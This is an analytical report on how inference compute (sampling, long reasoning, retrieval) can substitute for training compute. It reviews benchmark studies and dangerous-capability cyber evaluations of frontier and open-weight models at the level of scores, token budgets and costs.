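The ratio could also grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, suggests reasons why a larger model might gain more from extra inference. Its attempts may be better and more varied, its partial solutions may be better starting points, and it may judge its own answers more accurately. Levi's theory also predicts that better training makes each additional attempt more valuable. In the Qwen2.5 results, the smaller models gained more percentage points from search, but they started with much lower scores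 and so had more room to improve.

A more recent comparison used the same inference method for the smaller and larger models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open-weight models, including R1 and a 32B model trained on R1's reasoning. Each model generated eight answers to every question, and a majority vote determined the final answer.

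| Test | R1 | Distilled 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.2% | 64.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025, first paper | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| AIME 2025, second paper | 86.7% | 60.0% |

R1 beat the 32B model on all four tests, though by only one question on AIME 2024. It also beat the 32B model's vote on all four when it used a method that takes less compute by keeping only the first attempts to finish. This is a poor test of per-token compute because R1's 37 billion active parameters are close to the smaller model's 32 billion. It does show that a model trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning can still score lower than the stronger model, even with voting.

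Agarwal and colleagues also found that a search method can waste extra compute. They tested a beam search that keeps the continuations to which the model assigns the highest probability, without a separate scoring model. Wider beams made several models less accurate and helped none consistently. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-235B scored 33.3% with beam search and 83.3% with a majority vote, with a similar number of tokens on average. A fair comparison between two models therefore has to give each a method that suits it, as well as the same amount of compute.

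A larger model that answers directly can sometimes outperform a smaller model that reasons first. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models fine-tuned in these two ways. At the same number of parameters, reasoning models did better in 28 of 40 comparisons, but reasoning takes more compute because the answers are longer. At equal training FLOP, larger models that answered directly did better on most of the tests. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B model that answered directly needed a fifth of the training compute of a 3B reasoning model to reach similar accuracy.

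## Long chains of reasoning and the exchange rates measured on recent models

Sampling and search use inference compute by running a model many times. A reasoning model can use as much on a single attempt because it writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in late 2024, and most recent estimates of the exchange rate involve reasoning models.

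### How extra tokens improve an answer

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so if it has to answer a long problem at once, all the working must fit into that computation. Writing down intermediate results first spreads the work over many steps, because the model can read them back when it produces later tokens.

A longer chain of reasoning also gives the model a chance to correct errors. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and each is right 98% of the time. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or 36%. If the model corrects nine errors out of ten, each step ends up right 99.8% of the time, and the whole solution is right 90% of the time. The model can also drop a method that isn't working and try another. Unlike a separate sample, a second attempt within the same text can build on the results of the first.

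Models have to learn these habits. Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune their model before it could usefully revise its own answers. Developers now often start by fine-tuning on long worked solutions from a stronger model, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

Common methods compare each answer's reward with the average for its group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, before any rescaling. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe training a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model at the Chinese company Sina Weibo. They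 left out problems that the model always or never solved, and gave the most weight to those it solved about half the time.

They also trained the model to reason more briefly by moving some of the reward from longer correct answers to shorter ones. If a group's only correct answers had 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, the rewards would be 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1 each. This uses training compute to reduce the inference compute needed for the same score. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that a model can also learn when a problem deserves longer reasoning.

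### How much training compute reasoning was worth

Epoch AI estimated the benefit of reasoning in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). It fitted an S-curve relating the benchmark scores of a family of models to their pretraining compute, then used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. The compute-equivalent gain is that amount divided by the compute used for the reasoning model's likely predecessor.

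The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about 9 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI's estimates for the OpenAI and Anthropic models it studied, on GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks, ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than their predecessors.

Part of the gain comes from longer answers, which use more inference compute, so not all of it is a compute saving. Epoch AI could separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking. The two contributed about equally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

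If a tenfold gain is split evenly, each part contributes a factor of about 3.2, or half an OOM. Extended thinking therefore replaced about 0.5 OOM of training compute with 1 to 1.3 OOM more tokens, a rough exchange rate of 2 to 2.6 OOM of tokens per OOM of training compute. Together, the two parts replaced about 1 OOM of training compute with 1.3 to 1.8 OOM more tokens. This combined rate is lower partly because the reasoning training made the tokens more useful.

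Epoch AI based its estimate on few models and guessed which model each reasoning model came from. For example, it assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. It also did not adjust for other improvements in algorithms, which could have biased the result.

The benefit also varied by task. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models gained a lot in mathematics but little on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so the collection probably overstates how widely reasoning helps.

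### Whether reinforcement learning adds new ability

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by teaching it to solve new problems or by making it succeed more often on problems it already solves occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these effects by comparing coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. If training adds new ability, the trained model should still be ahead of the base model when both have many attempts.

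"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32B model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version.

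Suppose, for example, that training raises the success rate on one problem from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2, but lowers it on another from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100,000. The average success rate rises sharply. But with 1,000 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained one will probably solve only the first.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The original model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could already produce them.

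If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning largely uses training compute to save inference compute. Someone with a reliable checker could get similar coverage by sampling the original model many times. Without one, the trained model's higher accuracy on a single attempt is a real advantage. They found that fine-tuning a smaller model on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, let it solve problems it could not solve before.

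*ProRL*, a 2025 paper, claims that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, in which the choice of problems changes as the model improves. A curriculum could plausibly help because practice on easier problems may raise a model's success rate on a harder problem above zero, so that it can start to learn from the harder problem.

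The disagreement is partly about scale. Yue and colleagues studied openly available models from early 2025, and one of the programming models was trained for only 832 steps. They suggested that longer training, or practice over many rounds of interaction, might produce new abilities. Leading developers have since moved in that direction. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to scale up the later stages of training on a smaller model. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence about modest amounts of reinforcement learning but weak evidence about the largest current runs.

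### Ruiloba Portilla's analysis of public benchmark runs

The broadest recent estimate comes from Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a project for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He combined scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main comparisons used four benchmarks:

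- **GPQA Diamond:** the science questions that Epoch AI also used.
- **AIME 2025:** problems from an American mathematics competition.
- **Humanity's Last Exam:** expert-level questions from many fields.
- **AA Long Context Reasoning:** questions about long documents.

He sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote, and into bands of training compute each half an order of magnitude wide. In each combination he averaged the ten highest scores. He then joined the averages into one curve for each band of training compute, plotting score against tokens.

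Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. On a chart of training compute against tokens, which used the five highest scores in each cell, the curves of equal performance were roughly L-shaped. Tokens and training compute can therefore substitute for each other near the corner of the L, but not far along either arm.

Scores levelled off at high token counts in every half-year release period. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and the token count at which scores peaked generally grew. The number of points gained from a tenfold increase in tokens fell steadily over time on AIME, but rose and fell on the other benchmarks.

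### Checking the figure of 1.4

Ruiloba Portilla reports that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The figure comes from the point where two of the GPQA curves reach 70%. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach that score, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. These must be totals for many questions, since 1.6 million tokens is implausible for one multiple-choice question.

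The second number is 14.4 times the first, which is 1.16 OOM. The published 1.4 may have come from misreading a factor of 14 as 1.4 OOM. The corrected rate is still within the 2023 estimate of 1 to 2 for most language tasks, but neither figure is as precise as it looks. Each band is half an OOM wide, so two models whose bands are one OOM apart can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM.

| Way of reading the GPQA result | Exchange rate |
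|---|---|
| As published | 1.4 in tokens |
| From the token counts, with training one OOM apart | 1.2 in tokens |
| Same counts, with training 1.5 OOM apart | 0.8 in tokens |
| Same counts, with training 0.5 OOM apart | 2.3 in tokens |
| Training one OOM apart, converted to FLOP by the 20-to-1 rule | 0.7 in FLOP |

The last row assumes that the better-trained models have about 3.2 times as many active parameters. Many recent models don't follow that rule, so the true figure in FLOP could be higher or lower. On AA Long Context Reasoning, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about one order of magnitude more tokens than those trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, so the exchange rate in tokens is about 1, with the same uncertainty.

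Differences in release date may cause larger errors. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by 1.76 OOM a year. At that pace, releasing a model seven months later is worth about one OOM of training compute. If the 10^25 group were seven months newer on average, the extra tokens would make up for two OOM instead of one, and the true rate would be about 0.6. If the 10^24 group were newer, the true rate would be higher than 1.2.

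A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* pointed out that later models more often have reasoning training. Some of the apparent saving in training compute behind the estimate of 60 times a year may therefore come from using more inference compute. The same difference could affect the GPQA comparison, because a model that reaches 70% with few tokens may have been trained differently from one that needs many.

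Averaging the ten best scores in each cell can also distort the curves, because it keeps only the top quarter of a cell with 40 runs but every run in a cell with ten. Popular combinations of training compute and tokens will look better for that reason alone. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so many of those figures are estimates.

The levelling-off is also hard to interpret, because each curve joins different models. A curve can flatten because the models that write the most are inefficient, even if each of them would do better with more tokens. Xu and colleagues list several models that score 96% or more on AIME 2025, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The data also contain only single runs, so they don't show where repeated sampling with a good checker would stop helping. Ruiloba Portilla leaves this question for future work and describes his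 exchange rate as a snapshot from sparse data.

### Two models released together

OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison because they came out on the same day. The larger model took about nine times (0.95 orders of magnitude) as much training compute. Both are mixture-of-experts models, with 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion active parameters, so the larger uses only about 1.4 times as many FLOP per token. Counting tokens instead of FLOP therefore makes little difference here.

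Both models let the user choose how much reasoning they do. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla measured how many points the score rose per tenfold increase in tokens between low and high effort. The larger model scored higher at every effort level. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as many points per tenfold increase as the smaller model. On tau2-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools to help simulated customers, the smaller model gained more.

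If those slopes continued, the smaller model would need over 100,000 times as many tokens on SciCode to gain as many points as the larger model gains from a tenfold increase. That is far more than either model can usefully write. In practice, extra reasoning would not let the smaller model catch up on SciCode, but it would narrow the gap on tau2-bench.

The larger model generally had a greater advantage on benchmarks that Epoch AI's difficulty index ranks as harder. A small model that gains less from each token on hard tasks needs more tokens to make up for its missing training, so inference replaces training less effectively on those tasks. Ruiloba Portilla reaches this conclusion in his summary, and Snell and colleagues' results on hard mathematics questions support it. At one point, however, he contradicts his data by writing that inference replaces training most effectively on harder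 and longer tasks.

Each slope comes from just two settings, so chance could change the ratios considerably. A ratio also becomes very large when the larger model gains only a few points but the smaller one gains almost nothing. The direction of the pattern is more reliable than the figure of 5.15.

### When longer reasoning is worse

Longer chains of reasoning can also be less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues compared shorter and longer chains written by the same model for mathematics and science problems. Because models write more on harder problems, the comparison included only problems for which a model had produced both short and long chains. The table shows how often the answers were correct.

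| Model | Easy, shorter | Easy, longer | Hard, shorter | Hard, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 90% | 52% | 51% | 20% |

On easy problems, shorter chains were more accurate for every model. On hard problems, longer chains were better for Qwen3-32B and slightly better for gpt-oss-120b, but worse for R1. The model without reasoning training did much worse when it wrote more, which fits the idea that models need training to use long chains well.

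The comparison doesn't prove that the extra length caused the errors. A model may keep writing because it hasn't found an answer, and stopping it earlier would not produce one. But other experiments suggest that length itself can do harm. Gema and colleagues (2025), cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that longer reasoning could reinforce mistakes on artificial tasks such as counting with distracting information.

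Agarwal and colleagues think the differences between models come from the reinforcement learning method. The widely used GRPO method has a known bias related to answer length, and the Qwen team trained Qwen3 with a different method. This explanation is possible but unproven. DAPO-32B also did no better with long chains, even though its training method was supposed to reduce that bias.

No single strategy was best for all models. R1 did better when it generated several chains and the answer was chosen by a vote among the first to finish, while a model that benefits from long chains on hard problems should be allowed to complete them. When the researchers chose the best strategy at each budget, accuracy rose with compute. Overthinking therefore limits the useful length of one chain more than the useful amount of total inference compute.

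### Reasoning ability and knowledge

VibeThinker-3B scores unusually high for its size on mathematics and programming, but not on science questions that depend more on knowledge. Xu and colleagues tested VibeThinker themselves and took most of the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
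|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3% | 80.2% | 70.2% |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 73.6% | 56.8% | 81.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 93.2% | 81.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8% | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not disclosed | 91.7% | 87.4% | 91.9% |

VibeThinker probably didn't achieve its programming results by memorising test questions. In LeetCode contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, 123 of its 128 first submissions passed, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2.

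More inference widened the contrast between subjects. Xu and colleagues had the model write 32 solutions per problem, pick out five important claims in each, and check those claims itself. They then weighted each solution's vote for its answer by the share of its claims that passed, raised to the fifth power. One failed claim out of five would reduce a solution's weight from 1 to 0.8^5, or 0.33. This procedure raised the score on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, from 89.3% to 95.4%. On GPQA, it added only 2.7 percentage points while using over 30 times as much inference compute.

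Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning methods can fit into a small model, while broad knowledge needs many parameters. Their table only partly supports this. Phi4-Reasoning-Plus has about an eighth as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b but scored higher on GPQA, and another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, reached 76.2%. VibeThinker's weakness may therefore be due as much to its training data as to its size, especially since it started from a model that specialised in programming.

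Stronger models wrote many of the worked solutions VibeThinker learned from, so some of its skill comes from those models' training, as it does for the small models trained on R1's reasoning. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), the paper on the earlier VibeThinker-1.5B, reports that the model cost under $8,000 to develop and scored higher than DeepSeek R1 on AIME 2025.

### Looking up missing facts

Retrieval lets a model that lacks knowledge search a collection of documents and read the relevant ones before it answers. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, measured how much training compute retrieval can replace. They trained five models with different amounts of compute, then let them search the data they had learned from, about 1.2 trillion tokens.

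They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Much as Epoch AI did, they fitted an S-curve to the scores without retrieval, then used it to estimate how much training compute a model without retrieval would need to match each score achieved with retrieval.

| Training compute | Score without retrieval | Score with retrieval | Equivalent increase in training compute |
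|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times |
| 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 7.0 × 10^22 FLOP | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

The benefit averages just under 5 times, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. It falls at higher training compute, perhaps because a better-trained model has already learned more of what the documents contain. The comparison leaves out the compute for searching and reading, so it doesn't give an exchange rate between training and inference compute. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions made little difference on MMLU.

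Retrieval helped less with difficult science. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 1.5% to 74.0%, but its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose only from 30.6% to 34.8%. Adding majority votes and more varied documents brought the GPQA score to 36.8%. A relevant passage can be enough to answer a factual question, but to solve a hard scientific problem the model must also understand the passage and reason from it.

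On MMLU, however, retrieval helped more in science and mathematics (an average multiplier of 6.2) than in the humanities (2.5). Fang and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text may help the model process a question as well as supplying facts. They also found that the benefits of retrieval and voting were roughly additive on most tests, so a weak model can gain from using both.

### Equal budgets on unsolved mathematics

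Most of these benchmarks have known answers, and the best models are close to the top score on several. Open research problems leave much more room to measure the effect of a larger inference budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models the same budget on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved in August 2026, and Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty.

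Each model had one attempt per conjecture and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a formal language with an automatic proof checker. An attempt ended when the model succeeded, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. The models could run programs and search 476,000 mathematics papers, though access to those papers had not affected accuracy in a similar earlier benchmark.

| Model | Conjectures resolved |
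|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 |

Astra disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. Adamczewski and Bloom first priced its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. The actual prices were about twice as high, so Astra's unsuccessful attempts had cost $545 to $572. To correct for this, they left out a third solution, which had cost $405.

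Equal dollar budgets are not equal FLOP budgets, but the price difference favored the weaker model in tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol could process nearly twice as many tokens as Astra for $300 and still solved nothing.

Astra's lead of two solutions to none is less likely to be luck because it solved both conjectures repeatedly. Counting the original runs and further attempts with varying budgets and settings, it solved the first conjecture in all six attempts and the second in all four. Each solution cost less than $300. The other four models made a total of eight attempts at the same two conjectures, and all failed.

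Larger budgets helped Astra only to a limited extent. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved two conjectures in the benchmark run, which cost about $20,000, and five across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, or about 11 times as much. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without solving any.

Some of those attempts may have failed only at writing the formal proof. Before the benchmark existed, an OpenAI model had resolved another Erdős conjecture in an 18-page proof, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model with the right idea could easily use up its budget before finishing such a proof.

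The experiment doesn't give an exchange rate, because it includes no figures for training compute and didn't test the weaker models with larger budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol might solve one of Astra's conjectures for $3,000, or might not solve it at any practical cost. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The list doesn't include the compute used for that release, so it can't show how much of the progress came from better training and how much from more inference.

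## Evidence from cyber and biological tasks

The exchange rates in the previous sections come from games, mathematics, programming and science questions. Policymakers worry more about tasks such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. In cyber tests, researchers have found large gains from bigger inference budgets, especially for the newest models. The main biology studies did not vary the inference budget.

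### What counts as dangerous performance

Some developers define levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical, the higher level, in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but in August 2026 it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

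OpenAI can rate a model High as a precaution. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Irregular, a security company that tested the model, explains in *Model Evaluation* that early warning signs can be enough for this rating. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, where the rating concerns whether a model gives novices real help in making known biological or chemical weapons.

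Government institutes usually report a measurement instead of a pass or fail result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete, and counts how many steps of a simulated attack the model completes.

OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't specify an inference budget, but whether a model meets the definition can depend on that budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Testers who stopped at 2 million could wrongly conclude that the model falls below a threshold.

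### Which dangerous tasks suit extra inference

How far inference compute can replace training compute depends on three properties of the task. The first is how easily the user can check a result, because extra attempts help only if the user can recognise a success. The second is how much the user loses from a failed attempt, which limits how many they can make. The third is how much specialist knowledge the task needs, because long reasoning makes up for missing knowledge less well than for weak reasoning. The table sorts five kinds of task by these properties.

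| Task | Checking for success | Cost of a failed attempt | Specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software the user has a copy of | Quick with a working demonstration, slow by expert review | Computing time | High, but models have much of it |
| Building an attack against a private copy | Quick and automatic | Computing time | High, but models have much of it |
| Breaking into a defended network | Usually quick | May alert the defenders | High, including facts about that network |
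| Answering written questions in biology | Quick only if someone knows the answer | Computing time | High, but models have much of it |
| Laboratory work in biology | Slow, through experiments | Time, materials and possible injury | High, including manual skill |

The first two tasks resemble the programming problems on which repeated sampling worked best, but the last has almost none of the features that made sampling and search effective.

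Specialist knowledge has become less of a barrier in cyber tasks. In an earlier study, RAND gave people AI help with such tasks and found no statistically significant benefit. Participants almost never completed the harder challenges. By contrast, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI agents available in April 2026 made these abilities much more accessible, even to people without special expertise.

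### Cyber scores at larger token budgets

Until recently, a larger token budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because many models soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake. But AISI and Irregular found that models released in November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed.

AISI gave the models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with software that condensed their earlier work so they could keep going. Average success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any model solved them.

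These runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Irregular limited its runs by turns rather than tokens, with a maximum of 1,000 turns, and their costs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

A larger token budget isn't always better value. Irregular measures value by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose tokens cost 20 cents per million, and a model succeeds 1% of the time with 2 million tokens, 20% with 10 million and 25% with 50 million. The cost per success would be $40, $10 and $40. With the smallest budget, most attempts end too early, while with the largest, most of the spending goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. On their difficult tasks, both organisations found that the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew.

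The largest published gain comes from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to estimate models' time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million, a 3.4-fold increase for five times the tokens.

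Lyptus also estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, progress in new models would take about ten months to produce the 3.4-fold increase that came from the extra 8 million tokens.

The effect of the larger budget is probably smaller than the measured gain. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, Lyptus used the larger budget only on tasks the model had failed with the smaller one. A second try would raise the success rate even with the same number of tokens. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of completing a task, retrying its failures once raises that to 75%. The summary doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of longer attempts.

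A time horizon is also weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a complete attack. Irregular found that GPT-5.3 Codex did well on narrow, clearly defined tasks but completed none of the long scenarios in its CyScenarioBench test. The model did worse when a task needed prolonged coordination or well-timed decisions.

AISI's later tests suggest that token budgets matter even more for newer models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without this limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

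AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per run and thought performance would probably keep improving beyond that. These findings may not extend to other kinds of work. AISI notes that results from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons in software engineering, suggest larger budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks.

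### Whether weaker models gain as much

A weaker model can catch up only if it keeps improving as its inference budget grows. AISI found that models released before November 2025 gained from larger budgets, but less than newer models did. In May 2026, AISI again reported that recent models benefited disproportionately from higher token limits.

This difference can greatly increase the number of tokens an older model needs to match a newer one. Suppose that with 1 million tokens the older model succeeds 10% of the time and the newer one 20%, and that each doubling of tokens adds 3 percentage points for the older model and 6 for the newer one. The older model needs about 10 million tokens to reach 20%, 10 times as many as the newer one. If the newer model also uses 10 million tokens, it reaches 40%, and the older model needs about a billion tokens to match that, 100 times as many.

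Figures from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu AI) allow a similar calculation for real models. Z.ai timed three models on ExploitGym, a test of building attacks against known software flaws. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives the scores for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and for Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only approved organisations can use. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* adds those for the older GLM-5.2. Nobody had independently verified the results when CNA reported them.

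| Model | Tasks completed in two hours | Tasks completed in six hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 | 10 tasks (34%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 | 25 tasks (24%) |
| Mythos 5 | 181 | 247 | 66 tasks (36%) |

Z.ai adjusted the time limits for differences in speed between the models, so tripling the time roughly triples the inference budget. Mythos 5 gained by far the most tasks. GLM-5.2 gained almost as much in percentage terms, but from a much lower starting point.

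Two points per model are too few for a reliable curve, but they allow a rough estimate. If GLM-5.3 gained 25 more tasks each time its time limit tripled, it would need about 28 times as much time as Mythos 5 to match Mythos 5's two-hour score. If it gained 24% each time, it would need about 16 times as much. To match Mythos 5's six-hour score, it would need between 27 and 170 times as much time as Mythos 5. As in the invented example, the weaker model falls further behind when both have more inference compute.

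Extra training improved the score much more than extra time did. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with more reinforcement learning and other post-training. With a two-hour limit, it completed 76 more tasks than GLM-5.2, while tripling GLM-5.2's time added 10. Calculating an exchange rate between training and inference compute would also require knowing how much compute the extra training used.

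The contrast was even sharper on a range called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The range simulates a company network with strong security, and its designers did not deliberately include a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models succeeded in every run they completed. The table combines these results with the times and costs in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

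| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Better models reduced the cost of success from an unknown, possibly unlimited amount to $429, and then to $168.

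The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on an earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, and nearly completed the whole attack. Its failures on Zero Energy show that a model can come close to finishing one long attack and still have a very low success rate on a harder one. They don't rule out that a larger budget could have helped.

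### How far open-weight models are behind

Anyone can give an open-weight model a larger inference budget, so its starting ability matters most to people without access to the leading closed models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. AISI used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

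| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Result on the long simulated attack | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

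The same run cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers.

AISI estimates that open models lag by 4 to 7 months overall, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It treats the wider gap on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few cyber ranges. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

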